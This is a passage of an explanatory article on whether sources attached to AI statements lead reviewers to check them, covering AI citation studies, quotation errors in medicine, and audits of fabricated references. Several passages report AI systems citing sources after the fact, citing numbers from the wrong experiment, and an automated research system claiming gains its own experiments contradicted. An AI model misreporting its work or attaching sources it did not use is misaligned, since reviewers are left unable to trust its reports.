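# Do sources attached to every AI statement lead reviewers to check them?

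## What does attaching a source to every AI statement involve, and what counts as checking it?

AI systems that answer questions and write reports increasingly attach sources to what they write. A marker after a sentence, usually a number or a link, leads to a web page, scientific paper or data file that a reader can check if they doubt the sentence. The practice is a response to a well-known weakness of large language models, the systems that generate such text. They sometimes produce fluent falsehoods, and nothing in the wording distinguishes these from the true sentences around them. Research on the practice grew from 28 papers in 2023 to 96 in 2024, according to the count in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025).

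Some AI systems now cite a source for every statement. Kosmos, a research agent from Edison Scientific, reads about 1,500 papers and runs about 42,000 lines of code in an average session, then writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or a notebook of code. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025), who built the system, argue in *Kosmos* that this makes its reasoning traceable. Nobody could retrace work on that scale by rereading all of it, so the cited sources are the only practical way to check it.

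Statement-level provenance is a record, attached to each statement, of the source or evidence it is based on. A reviewer is anyone responsible for judging whether a text is right before others use it, such as a referee, editor, lawyer or analyst. Checking means opening the source, finding the relevant part and comparing it with the statement. A source supports a statement if a fair reading of the source confirms it. Glancing at a link and deciding that the journal sounds respectable, or recalling that the statement is true, may lead to the right verdict but does not count as checking.

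Whether reviewers check is an empirical question. An attached source could make them more likely to check because it is easy to reach, or less likely to because it makes the statement seem already supported.

### One sentence, four grades of provenance

*Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents* (Yin, Du and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Argonne National Laboratory in the United States, gives the example of an AI research agent that writes, "The new method improves accuracy by 4.2 percentage points." The agent's own experiment log records a smaller gain, or none.

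At minimum, a system can attach a link to a whole document, here the full log or a long paper, which the reviewer then has to search for the right number. A link to a passage saves that search by opening the document at the right paragraph or table row. Most research uses one of these two kinds of link. In the survey by Schreieder and colleagues, 43% of studies cite whole documents, 40% cite paragraphs, and 12% cite single sentences.

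A verbatim quotation puts the source's words next to the statement, so the reviewer can compare the two immediately. But the reviewer relies on the system to choose the right words. A quotation might give the 4.2-point gain exactly but leave out the next line, which limits the gain to one of five test sets.

A statement can also rest on a source without quoting it. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to label each link between an answer sentence and a source sentence as quotation, compression or inference. If the source gives accuracies of 80.5% and 84.7% and the model calculates the difference of 4.2 points, that difference is an inference, and the reviewer has to redo the subtraction instead of matching words. The language models they tested were good at labelling and locating quotations but much worse at inferences. The labelled links are therefore least reliable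 for inferences, which take reviewers the most work to check.

The fullest grade is a record of the steps from data to statement. Yin and colleagues set out six entries for the accuracy claim:

1. the experiment log
2. the draft manuscript
3. the step that extracted the claim from the draft
4. the claim itself, tied to one row and one value in the log
5. the step in which a program compared the two numbers
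6. the verdict, "unsupported", with the claimed value and the recorded value side by side

This much detail helps because a number can be real but wrong for the claim it supports. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from papers that AI agents had written for a public benchmark. Of the claims without proper support, about four in five used a number that existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. Testing whether the number appeared anywhere in the files let through 87–95% of these misattributed values. A link to the results folder would have looked like a valid source for them.

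### Four things a checker may want to know

A reviewer looking at a source may be asking whether it exists, whether it supports the statement, whether the AI actually used it, or whether the source itself is correct. A source can pass some of these checks and fail others, in almost any combination.

The easiest check is whether the cited work exists. Searching for the title or following the link usually exposes a fabricated reference, meaning one to a work that does not exist.

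Support is harder to check, partly because it has more than one component. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026), a benchmark for Chinese legal research reports, separates fidelity (whether the report describes the source accurately, including its conditions and exceptions) from applicability (whether the source bears on the claim). A report can describe a real statute correctly but cite it for a broader claim than it covers. A citation to a real source that does not support the claim is called a quotation error.

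Support also comes in degrees. *Verified Misguidance* (2026) grades AI citations on five levels:

- supported, where the source bears out every claim in the sentence
- amplified, where the sentence drops a critical qualifier
- contradicted, where the sentence reverses a hedged claim or states it without conditions
- misattributed, where the source offers only tangential evidence
- fabricated, where the source supports none of it

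The accuracy sentence would count as amplified if the 4.2 points appeared in the log for only one test set. Any yes-or-no count of bad citations needs a cutoff on this scale, and two studies with different cutoffs will report different failure rates for the same text.

A reader cannot see whether the AI used the source it cites. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that says so. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have produced it from training and then found a document that agreed. The output is identical in both cases. The paper's experiments suggest that up to 57% of citations were added after the fact in this way.

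Testing whether an answer depends on its source requires an intervention, such as changing the source and seeing whether the answer changes too. Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) tried this on five cases in *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, and the answer changed to match the altered source every time. Five cases are very few, and both authors work for the organisation that develops the system.

How much this matters depends on the reviewer's purpose. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes a source that corroborates an output from a source in the training data that contributed to it. A corroborating source supports a sentence regardless of which model wrote it, so corroboration is enough for a reviewer deciding only whether the sentence is fit to publish. A reviewer deciding how far to trust the system next time needs more, because a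 model that searches for supporting sources after writing may pass over documents that disagree.

The last thing to check is whether the source itself is correct, because a model can cite a document accurately and repeat its mistake. Evaluations do not always separate this from whether the source supports the statement. To test Kosmos, Mitchener and colleagues gave scientists 102 statements from its reports. The scientists tried to reproduce each statement or find support for it in the literature, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos had cited. They judged 79.4% of the statements accurate, so about one statement in five can be wrong even in a fully sourced report. The figure does not show how often the cited sources supported the statements.

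Most of what follows concerns support, since that is what a marker after a sentence seems to promise.

### From marker to correction

An AI report might contain 40 statements, each with a source. All 40 sources exist, but four do not support the statements they accompany. A reviewer has to decide whether the report can go out.

To catch one of the four bad statements by checking, the reviewer must complete six steps in order: notice the marker, open the source, find the passage, compare it with the statement, decide that the two do not match, and correct, remove or query the statement. If the reviewer fails at any step, the bad statement gets through.

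Reviewers describe failures throughout this process. In *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 peer reviewers in AI and human-computer interaction. Some never opened citations in background sections if the argument sounded reasonable. One thought that people who do not know a field well cannot check 90% of its citations, which is a failure at the comparing step. Another avoided strongly criticizing work in unfamiliar areas, so the authors might never hear about a suspected problem.

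People may doubt an AI's text without correcting it. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) asked 26 researchers to edit AI-written text. In one condition, an interface broke the AI's answers and the source papers into separate claims and marked the claims that lacked support. With this interface, the researchers trusted the AI less than they did with ordinary citations, but they kept about as much of its text. They were editing under time pressure, not reviewing for publication.

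Because the steps come in sequence, their success rates multiply. Suppose the reviewer notices every marker, opens half the sources, finds the right passage in 80% of those, sees the mismatch in 75% of the bad cases that get that far, and acts on 90% of the mismatches. These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is instructive:

0.5 × 0.8 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.27

The reviewer would catch about one of the four bad statements. Links that always opened at the right passage would raise the share caught only to 0.34, while opening every source, with no other change, would double it to 0.54. More precise sourcing mostly helps reviewers find the relevant passage and compare it with the statement, so it does much less good if they never open the source.

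A statement is checkable if a reviewer could open its source and compare the two, and it is checked once somebody has done so. Software can score whether a statement is checkable with no human present, but a person has to do the checking. All 40 statements in the example are checkable, yet the report could still go out without anyone having opened a source.

### Counting what reviewers catch

Nobody knows in advance how many statements in an ordinary report are bad, so nobody can say what share of them a reviewer caught. Researchers therefore plant false or unsupported statements, called seeded errors, and keep a list of them. The detection rate is the share of bad statements that the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of good statements that the reviewer rejects. If the reviewer of the 40-statement report rejects three of the four bad statements and two of the 36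 good ones, the detection rate is 75% and the false rejection rate is about 6%.

Both rates are necessary. A reviewer who rejects every statement has a perfect detection rate but hasn't separated the bad statements from the good ones. Accepting all 40 statements would be 90% accurate, because 36 are good, but would catch none of the four bad ones. A bad statement may happen to be true, but the reviewer should still reject it as it stands because the evidence the report cites does not support it.

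Automated checking involves the same trade-off. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a strict program that traces numbers in AI-written papers back to the runs that produced them. It certified 85 of the labelled claims, and human annotators agreed that 78 of those were traceable. But the annotators also judged 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample, and 72% in another, to be traceable. Anyone who treated uncertified claims as false would therefore have rejected more traceable claims than untraceable ones. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable claims, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

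### The case for provenance, and what it assumes

*Design Sketches* (December 2025), from Forethought, a research group focused on society's transition to advanced AI, describes the most ambitious version of the idea, which it calls "provenance tracing". A reader who hovers over any claim in a news article or an AI answer would see the chain of citations behind it, the original data, the assumptions behind the method and a reliability score for each link. Software would split documents into single claims, trace their references back and mark down sources that cite each other in circles. AI output without sources would earn little trust, which would give developers a reason to supply them.

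Forethought expects experts and other software to do the checking, because it concedes that most people will not care enough to seek such tools out. Ordinary readers would still benefit, much as weather satellites improve forecasts for people who never see the satellite data. Forethought expects most of the benefit to come from deterrence, because people who know that a lie will make them look bad are less likely to lie. This assumes that somebody inspects the traces often enough, and that being caught is damaging enough, to deter writers. Deterrence can work with few checks, as it does with tax audits. But it applies less well to AI-written reports than to politicians or pundits, because a language model that attaches the wrong source has no reputation to protect. The pressure has to fall on its developer, who must then improve the model.

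Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, make a narrower proposal, for AI agents that write research reports. Now that generating a report is cheap, they argue, the bottleneck is finding out which passage supports which sentence. They call an agent auditable if independent reviewers can verify its claims with far less effort than it took to generate them, and they propose four measures:

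- provenance coverage, the share of claims with a complete path back to sources
- provenance soundness, the share of citations whose source really does entail the claim
- contradiction transparency, the share of conflicts between sources that the report discloses
- audit effort, the average number of minutes an expert needs to verify a claim

If its paths are complete, the 40-statement report scores 1.0 on coverage and 0.9 on soundness.

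The motivating case is an evaluation of The AI Scientist, an earlier automated research system. The system had produced a paper claiming more efficient training, although the paper's own experiments used more computing resources. Outside evaluators needed hours with the code and logs to establish this, close to the effort of doing the research themselves.

The assumption here, plausible as far as it goes, is that effort is what holds reviewers back and that they will check once checking is easy. At three minutes a statement, checking the 40-statement report would take two hours, which is little compared with weeks of research but a lot compared with the minutes an agent needs to write it. Effort is not the only obstacle either. The reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed complained of lack of time, but they also regarded citations as the author's responsibility and as less important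 than a paper's novelty. A faster tool would not change those attitudes. Rasheed and colleagues also suggest estimating audit effort automatically, by counting the steps and sources behind each claim, but a report could score very well on that count even if nobody read it.

Yin and colleagues are more cautious about their own format, describing a claim record as a "stable handle for review" and not a guarantee of truth. They accept that the format is worthwhile only if it reduces reviewers' work instead of becoming "another artifact reviewers ignore". They suggest testing this by having reviewers assess AI-generated manuscripts with and without the records and measuring how long it takes them to find the unsupported claims.

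## How often do scientists misstate the papers they cite, and do they read them?

Scientific papers cited sources for their statements long before AI systems did, and since the 1980s researchers have been checking whether those sources support the statements. Most of the papers had passed peer review, so the error rates show how much bad sourcing remains after authors, editors and referees have all had a chance to check.

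### What counts as a misquotation

In these studies, a "quotation" is any statement that an author attributes to a source, word for word or not. Most of the studies come from medicine. Researchers typically choose a few journals in their specialty, draw a random sample of references, find the sentences that cite each one, and read the cited papers to see whether they support those sentences. In the more careful studies, two people judge each case independently. Misspelled names and wrong page numbers do not count as quotation errors, because they make a source harder to find without changing whether it supports the statement.

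Almost all the studies separate major from minor errors. An error is major if the source contradicts the statement, has nothing to do with it or fails to back it up. It is minor if the statement gets a detail wrong or goes somewhat further than the source but keeps its basic meaning. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited “facts” in medical research articles*, collected examples from earlier studies, including these:

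| Statement in the citing paper | What the cited source contains | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Drinking alcohol raises the risk of oesophageal cancer | A paper on treatment, with nothing on causes | Major (unrelated) |
| Blood lead in a group of people is below the level usually associated with kidney insufficiency | A study of rats whose kidney insufficiency persisted after their blood lead had returned to normal | Major (contradicts) |
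| Blood levels of retinol have no association with cancer | No association with breast cancer | Minor (too general) |
| "42 patients" | 42 abscesses in 40 patients | Minor (wrong detail) |

The retinol example shows how much depends on the cutoff. The sentence would mislead a reader who wanted to know about lung cancer, and it would probably count as "amplified" on the five-level scale for AI citations described earlier, because it drops a critical qualifier. Two raters can easily disagree about such cases. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) found good overall agreement in the five studies that measured it, with an average kappa of 0.76, where 0 is the level expected from chance and 1 is perfect. But kappa was only 0.26 in the one study that calculated it separately for minor errors, so the figures for major errors are more reliable.

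Studies also differ over secondary references, where an author cites a review article for a finding that the review took from another source. Some count these as minor errors and others do not count them. The author's statement may well be true, but a reader who opens the review finds another citation instead of the evidence.

### One in four, or one in six

Jergas and Baethge pooled 28 medical studies covering 7,321 references and estimated that 25.4% of references involved some error and 11.9% a major one. At that rate, an article with 50 references has about six that do not support the statement at all. Error rates in the individual studies ranged from 6.7% to 83%, and Jergas and Baethge advise "extreme caution" with the averages. Excluding secondary references, where the studies allowed it, lowered the overall estimate from 25.4% to 21.5%.

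The total error rate also depends on the denominator. Most of the studies divided the number of errors by the number of references checked. But authors often cite the same reference several times for different statements, and each of those citations can be wrong. If an article lists 100 references, cites them 166 times and gets 24 of those citations wrong, it has 24 errors per 100 references, but only 14.5% of its citations are wrong.

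This example uses Mogull's numbers, scaled down. In 15 studies of original research articles, there were 804 errors among 3,337 references, a ratio of 0.241. Dividing the errors by an estimated 5,535 quotations instead gives 14.5%. About two-thirds of the errors were major, equivalent to about 9% of all quotations. Mogull also excluded secondary references where possible, but dividing by quotations instead of references explains most of the gap between 14.5% and the 25.4% estimate.

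The error rate per quotation is more useful to a reader who wonders whether the source behind a particular sentence supports it, and it more closely matches an AI report with a source on every statement. But ten of the 15 studies did not report how many quotations they covered. Mogull estimated the number by multiplying their reference counts by 1.66, the average number of quotations per reference in four studies that reported both. This can make the error rate too low. One study of eye journals counted only the first citation of each of 200 references and found 50 errors, a rate of 25%, which Mogull's method reduces to 15.1%.

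In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, Baethge and Jergas (2025) updated their review from a decade earlier with 18 more studies, for a total of 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. This time they calculated error rates as a share of quotations, again using estimates where a study gave only references. They found errors in 16.9% of quotations (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%) and major errors in 8.0%.

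The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% comes from a change in counting method, not from more accurate citation. When Baethge and Jergas applied the new method to the original 28 studies, the rate was 17.0%. They also found no trend over time in quotations published between 1984 and 2022, though the uncertainty allows for a slow improvement of perhaps four percentage points in a decade.

The 16.9% average is, if anything, too low. The error rate averaged 12.7% in the 22 studies where Baethge and Jergas had to estimate the number of quotations, and 21.5% in the other 24. They take this to mean that their method is conservative, which fits the example of the eye journals, though the two groups of studies may differ in other ways. Roughly one quotation in six has something wrong with it, and about one in twelve is not supported at all by its source. Any particular set of journals could be far from the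 average, since Baethge and Jergas expect a new study to find anything from 5% to 46%. Error rates were only slightly lower in journals with a high impact factor.

### Asking the authors of the cited papers

Outside medicine, there are fewer studies, and most are small. In the largest, *How do authors perceive the way their work is cited?* (2025), Wakeling, Paramita and Pinfield used software to extract citations from open-access journals, then emailed nearly 128,000 cited authors and showed each of them one real citation of their work. Of the 2,648 who replied, 16.6% disagreed that the citation was appropriate.

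That is very close to the medical rate, and so is the figure for serious errors. Of the respondents, 6.5% said their article had nothing to do with the statement, and another 1.6% said it contradicted the statement. The total is 8.1%, compared with 8.0% for major errors in medicine. The rate of inappropriate citations ranged from 13.1% in the physical and environmental sciences to 20.4% in engineering, but differences of this size could be due to chance.

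The agreement between two such different methods is reassuring, but the survey has limitations. Only about 2% of the authors replied, and those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Four-fifths of the respondents worked in the health or life sciences, so the survey provides little evidence about history or economics. They knew the cited paper better than any outside rater, but they may have taken offence at a fair summary. They do not seem to have been especially strict, however, since 44% of those who thought the citation oversimplified their article still considered it appropriate.

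Authors found 69% of citations that provided background appropriate, compared with 76% of those that credited a method or a tool. The gap was larger between citations of a central element of the cited article, which 83% of authors found appropriate, and citations of a background element, which only 39% did. Some of the peer reviewers whom Fang and colleagues interviewed never opened citations in background sections, so they skipped citations that are somewhat more likely to be inappropriate.

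Outside medicine, too, the error rate depends on what counts as an error. In Times Higher Education's *Quarter of citations in top journals ‘wrong or misleading’* (2020), two researchers who had examined five leading science journals, including *Nature* and *Science*, reported that 25% of citations did not substantiate the statement they were attached to. About half of these were attached to statements no source could substantiate, such as a one-sentence methods section saying that the authors followed another paper's methods. The reader cannot tell from the cited paper whether they did. Without those cases, the rate is about 12%.

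The harm these errors do is less certain. In an earlier study of psychiatric articles, Baethge judged 21% of wrong quotations to be highly important to the message of the paper, 74% to be of intermediate importance and 5% to be negligible. The best-known case is a short letter from 1980 on opioid use among hospital inpatients. Chen, Teplitskiy and Jurgens (2025), in *The Noisy Path from Source to Citation*, recount how later authors used it as evidence that opioid prescriptions were safe in general. By 2017 more than 600 publications had cited the letter, and fewer than a fifth of them mentioned the hospital setting. Because the letter is so short, it seems unlikely that all the other authors read it and missed the setting.

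### Misprints as tracers

A misquotation can come from haste, wishful reading or never having opened the source. In *Read before you cite!* (2002), Simkin and Roychowdhury proposed using misprints to estimate how many authors cite a paper without reading it. Few authors are likely to mistype a page number in exactly the same way, so when the same wrong number appears in many reference lists, most of those authors probably copied the reference from another paper.

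Their main example is a 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless, which starts on page 1181 of its journal volume. A citation database listed about 4,300 citations of it, 196 of which contained a misprint. There were only 45 different misprints, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

The 196 misprinted references contain 45 different misprints, each of which somebody must have made first. Simkin and Roychowdhury count the other 151 references as copies because they repeat an earlier misprint. If all 45 authors who introduced a misprint had consulted the paper itself, then 45 of the 196 authors with a misprint, or 23%, had read it.

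This estimate covers fewer than 5% of the citations, and it is generous to assume that everybody who mistyped the reference had read the paper. To extend the estimate to all 4,300 citations, Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *An introduction to the theory of citing*, use misprints to trace how references spread. Each new misprint led on average to 151/45, or about 3.4, further copies, including copies of copies. People who copy a reference don't know whether it contains a misprint, so correct references should spread at about the same rate. Each reference taken from the original therefore accounts for about 4.4 references, counting itself and its copies. The share taken from the original is then 1/4.4, or 23% again.

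The full model allows for misprints that arise during copying. Each new author consults the original with probability R and otherwise copies the reference from a randomly chosen earlier paper. Either way, the author introduces a new misprint with probability M. If N is the number of citations so far and T is the number that contain a misprint, then each new citation increases T on average by

M + (1 − R)(1 − M) × T/N

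The first term is the chance of a new misprint. The second is the chance that the author copies, does so accurately, and happens to copy a reference that is already wrong. If the share of misprinted references has settled at a constant level, and D is the number of different misprints, it follows that

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D) = (45/196) × (4,104/4,255) ≈ 0.22

The share had probably not settled, because the first citation was presumably correct and misprints take time to spread. The 196 misprints therefore understate the amount of copying, and correcting for this lowers R to about 0.17.

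Simkin and Roychowdhury's follow-up, *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, applied the model to twelve well-known papers, mostly in physics. Their simulations gave values of R from 10% to 49% for individual papers. If R is the same for all twelve, the median estimate is 18%, with a 95% probability that R is below 34%. This estimate is the basis for the often repeated claim that only about 20% of authors read the papers they cite.

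### Copied references and unread papers

The model estimates how many authors copied a reference, not how many skipped the paper. An author can read a paper and later copy its bibliographic details from somewhere else. In *Sloppy Science*, a post on the blog of Princeton's technology policy centre (CITP), the writer reports doing this many times and calls it a fallacy to treat copying as proof of not reading.

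Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they cannot rigorously prove that people who copy a misprinted citation have not read the paper. They argue that not reading is the simplest explanation, and that anyone who had used a wrong page number to look for the paper would probably have noticed the mistake. The second argument is reasonable for people who found the paper through the faulty reference, but it does not apply to those who already had a copy. Misprints alone therefore cannot show whether someone read the paper, since readers and non-readers can copy the same wrong page number. Copying is even weaker evidence today because many authors paste ready-made reference entries into their papers, and 39 of the 94 authors surveyed for *GhostCite* (2026) do so without checking them.

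R can also overstate the share of readers, because the original paper defines a "reader" as anybody who consulted the article or another trusted source, such as a well-maintained database, when compiling the reference. Somebody who took the correct page number from a database and never opened the article counts as a reader. The true share could therefore be higher or lower than R.

The model assumes that readers and people who copy citations make misprints equally often, but careful readers may make fewer. This would undermine the simplest version of the argument, in which readers made all 45 original misprints. It hardly affects the full model, where R depends on how much misprints spread and very little on who makes them. Even if readers never made a misprint, the formula for a settled share would still give about 22%.

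Errors in the database are a more serious problem. Stegmann (2002), in a reply also titled *Read before you cite!*, looked into the misprint that occurred 78 times, which gives the page as 118 instead of 1181. Stegmann could open five of the papers to which the database attributed this misprint. Three of them had printed the correct page number, so in those cases the database had introduced the error and nobody had copied it.

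Simkin and Roychowdhury reject coincidence as an explanation for repeated misprints. They estimate that a typical reference can be mistyped in more than 50 likely ways, so a misprint with a one-in-fifty chance should appear about four times among 196 misprints, not 78 times. That is a good argument against coincidence among human typists, but a database that sometimes drops the last digit can produce the same misprint repeatedly.

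Five papers are too few to estimate how often this happened. Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 apparently misprinted citations against the original articles and found that 16 (18%) were correct in print. They also found that some repeats came from papers that shared an author, who may have reused an old reference list. Counting each of these groups once removes 39 repeats and raises the first estimate from 23% to 29%. If three-fifths of the 78 common misprints were also database errors, as in Stegmann's tiny sample, and none overlapped with the shared-author repeats, the estimate would rise to about 41%. These corrections could not raise it much further, and most of the references would still be copies.

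A physicist who had studied citation statistics also thought the 20% estimate was too low and put the share of authors who read the original at 50%, according to *How Many Cited Papers are Not Read by Citing Authors?* (2003), a newsletter item from the US Office of Research Integrity. The item gives no method for the 50% figure, so it is best treated as an informed guess.

Simkin and Roychowdhury later offered some indirect support for their figure in *A mathematical theory of citing*. They note that the correlation between how many people read a paper in an online archive and how many cite it is only about 0.45, so readership explains about 20% of the variation in citations. This has little bearing on the share of authors who read what they cite. The correlation could be just as low even if every citing author had read the paper, because some papers give their readers much more reason to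 cite them than others.

It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond famous papers, the only ones with enough misprints to analyse. Simkin and Roychowdhury expect less copying for obscure papers, because authors more often come across these directly instead of through other reference lists. Using citation data from one physics journal, they estimate that about 33% of those who cite an average paper have read it. But *How status of research papers affects the way they are read* (Teplitskiy, Duede and colleagues, 2022), which surveyed 9,380 authors in 15 fields about references in their own papers, found that they reported knowing more highly cited papers better. Both findings could be correct, since an author may know a famous paper well and still copy its page number from somebody else.

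### When authors copy the claim as well

A copied misstatement is better evidence than a copied page number that a scientist didn't read the original, because a reader of the original would have had a chance to notice the misstatement. Simkin and Roychowdhury describe an early example in which two sociologists of science introduced three distortions when quoting a passage from a book by the philosopher Ortega. Of seven later papers that cited the sociologists and quoted the same passage, six repeated all three.

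Wakeling and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a commentary criticizing a scale that medical researchers use to rate the quality of studies. Other researchers examined indirect quotations of the commentary and found that 98% presented it as supporting the scale. They concluded that the vast majority of those who cited the commentary had not read it. Researchers tend to pick such cases because something has gone badly wrong, so the cases show that some scientists cite papers they haven't read, but not how common this is.

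Chen and colleagues looked for the same effect on a large scale. Their software matched each sentence reporting a finding with the most similar sentence in the cited paper, and scored how closely the two agreed, from 1 (completely different claims) to 5 (identical claims). They compared about 50,000 pairs of papers that cited the same original claim. In each pair, one paper cited only the original, while the other also cited an intermediate paper that had cited the original. The papers with an intermediary scored only 0.06 points lower. When the intermediary had reported the claim less faithfully, later papers tended to do so too.

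The effect is in the direction one would expect if some authors learn what a source says from other people's summaries, but it is very small. The true effect may be larger, because authors who rely on an intermediate paper do not always cite it, and those who cite one may still have read the original. The score is also only a rough measure of errors, since a fair summary in different words can lose points.

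Authors can also read a source closely and still repeat its mistakes. *Citing is Easy, Reading is Hard*, an essay on Mindwise, the University of Groningen's psychology blog, gives the example of a question used in a 1986 book to test whether psychologists understood basic statistics. The question compares two groups of 20 people and gives the degrees of freedom, a number that follows from the group sizes, as 18 instead of 38. At least four later publications about statistical mistakes reproduced the question almost word for word, including the error. Their authors had evidently paid attention to the text but had not recalculated the number.

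### What authors admit

Klitzing, Hoekstra and Strijbos (2019), in *Literature practices*, asked first authors who had published in five psychology and education journals how they had handled the sources for a recent article. Of the 104 who answered the question on reading, 80 (77%) said they had not read every source they cited in full. About a third (32%) said they had cited secondary sources.

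The 77% is a share of authors, whereas Simkin and Roychowdhury's result that some 80% of citers do not read the original is a share of citations, so the first figure doesn't confirm the second. An author who read 59 sources in full and skimmed one more belongs to the 77%. Reading selectively may also be adequate, since most of the authors said they concentrated on the results section, which is often where the evidence for a statement is. The survey shows that partial reading is normal, but not how many sources went unopened.

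Only 27% of the authors whom Klitzing and colleagues contacted took part, and some had to recall work from more than two years earlier. Authors who took shortcuts may have been less willing to take part or to answer frankly, so the true rates of shortcuts could be higher.

Authors may also skip or barely read a source because it matters little to their work. In the survey by Teplitskiy and colleagues, authors said that 54% of the references they were asked about had at most a minor influence on their research choices, such as prompting an extra sentence in the discussion. Klitzing and colleagues found that authors had included an average of 29% of their sources to show expertise. Editors had asked more than half the authors to add a source, and all of those authors complied at least in part. An author who adds a source to satisfy an editor has little reason to study it.

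Scientists who find their own work miscited usually do nothing about it. About half the authors surveyed by Klitzing and colleagues felt that a colleague had cited them inaccurately, but few had told the colleague. In a much larger survey by Wakeling and colleagues, 46% had come across an inappropriate citation of their work and taken no action, while 11% had acted, usually by writing to the citing authors.

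### From authors to reviewers of AI text

Authors choose their sources, often know them already, and may cite them to give credit or please an editor. In Klitzing and colleagues' survey, authors were familiar with an average of 62% of their sources before they began searching. A reviewer of an AI report, by contrast, receives a statement and its source together and may never have seen the source before. Unlike an author, the reviewer also has the job of finding mistakes.

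These differences could make reviewers check sources more or less often than authors do. A reviewer has more reason to be suspicious, but checking takes more work when each source is unfamiliar. An author may also cite a familiar paper correctly from memory without reopening it, which a reviewer who does not know the paper cannot do. Neither the 20% from the misprint model nor the 23% of authors who read all their sources in full should therefore be used to estimate how many sources a reviewer opens.

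The evidence on quotation errors applies better to AI statements with sources. A statement can cite a real source with a plausible title that doesn't support it, and the error can last for years even though any reader could check it. Checking can also be slow when a citation points to a whole document. The two researchers who examined leading science journals needed two months to check their sample, partly because the references rarely gave page numbers, and one cited a 1,000-page textbook. Links to the exact passage would remove much of that work, but scientific citations seldom include them, so we can't tell from them whether people would check more if they had such links.

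The error rate in published papers also cannot show how many errors reviewers catch. Suppose 17% of the quotations in a journal are wrong. That rate would result if 20% were wrong in the submitted manuscripts and reviewers had authors correct 15% of the errors, or if 34% were wrong and reviewers had authors correct half.

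## Do peer reviewers and other professional checkers look up references?

Peer reviewers seem to look up few of the references in the papers they judge. The evidence is mostly indirect, and one of the most striking figures comes from only 30 people.

### What reviewers say they do

*GhostCite* surveyed researchers, mainly in AI and computer security, and received 94 valid responses. Only 30 respondents answered the questions for reviewers. Seven said they check the reference section carefully, 18 skim it and five do not check it, so the paper reports that 76.7% of reviewers do not thoroughly check references. With so few respondents, the true share could be from about 59% to 88%.

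Reviewers who look at the reference list mostly look for missing related work. In the survey, 28 said they look for this, and only about ten said they look at whether the cited papers exist. Two of the 30 said they frequently click on a DOI, a permanent link to a paper, to check that it exists. Another 13 do so occasionally, and half do so rarely or never. The survey did not cover whether reviewers compare a source with the statement it is cited for, which is the only way to catch a quotation error.

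Respondents described themselves as more careful when writing their own papers. Of the 75 who use AI tools, 65 (86.7%) said they always verify a reference from an AI tool, even if it looks perfect. Yet 39 of all 94 respondents (41.5%) admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, as mentioned earlier. Both could be true, since someone may distrust a chatbot and trust Google Scholar, and two-thirds of the 39 said they rarely did it. Other answers are harder to reconcile. Of 84 authors, 48 said they always verify that a cited paper contains the claim, yet 38 of the same 84 would cite a paper from its abstract or title if they could not get the full text. *GhostCite* suggests that people overstate their diligence in surveys. If reviewers do so too, the share who do not check carefully is more likely to be above 76.7% than below it.

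### Invented references in print

*GhostCite* also examined references that had passed review. Its software extracted 2.2 million references from 56,381 papers at eight leading AI and security conferences from 2020 to 2025, and searched for each title in databases and on the web. It found no close match for 2,530, which researchers then searched for by hand. About half were real papers and a fifth were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid, as 603 were untraceable and 136 had seriously wrong details. The invalid references appeared in 604 papers, or 1.07% of those examined.

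The share of papers affected stayed between 0.76% and 0.98% from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61% in 2025. AI writing tools seem the likely cause of the rise, but untraceable references existed before ChatGPT. One security paper from 2022 cited an article from the proceedings of a 2021 conference, which contain no such article. Some invalid references are honest mistakes. Sixteen papers gave the same wrong title for a real machine-learning paper, probably because the "cite" button on a widely used reviewing website supplied it.

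The true number of invalid references could be much higher. The researchers found no invalid references among 400 that the software had passed, but that result is compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or some 16,000 of the 2.2 million references. The software also compared only titles, so it would pass an invalid reference that had a real title. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, describes one such reference, with the correct conference but entirely wrong authors and a page number on which no paper starts.

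In medicine, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a larger audit as a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they used an automated system to examine 2.5 million open-access papers published since January 2023. For each reference with a database identifier, the system compared the identifier's record with the details in the citing paper. If they did not match, it searched four databases for the title and counted the reference as fabricated if none contained it.

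Of 97.1 million references, 4,046 (about one in 24,000) were fabricated. Quotation errors are far more common, affecting about one medical quotation in six. The fabricated references appeared in 2,810 papers, 91% of which had only one or two. But in a 2025 paper on a technique in urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references that the system could check were fabricated. These fabricated references fitted the paper's narrow topic and named real urologists as authors.

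The system's precision was 91%, so about one in eleven of the references it flagged as fabricated was probably a false alarm. Topaz and colleagues did not estimate how many fabricated references it missed. According to Practical Neurology, they also left out references without a PubMed identifier, which an invented paper may well lack. The total is therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

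A similar audit by Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, covered nearly 18,000 papers from computational linguistics conferences. All three audits found a sharp rise:

| Audit | Papers | Earlier share affected | Latest share affected |
|---|---|---|---|
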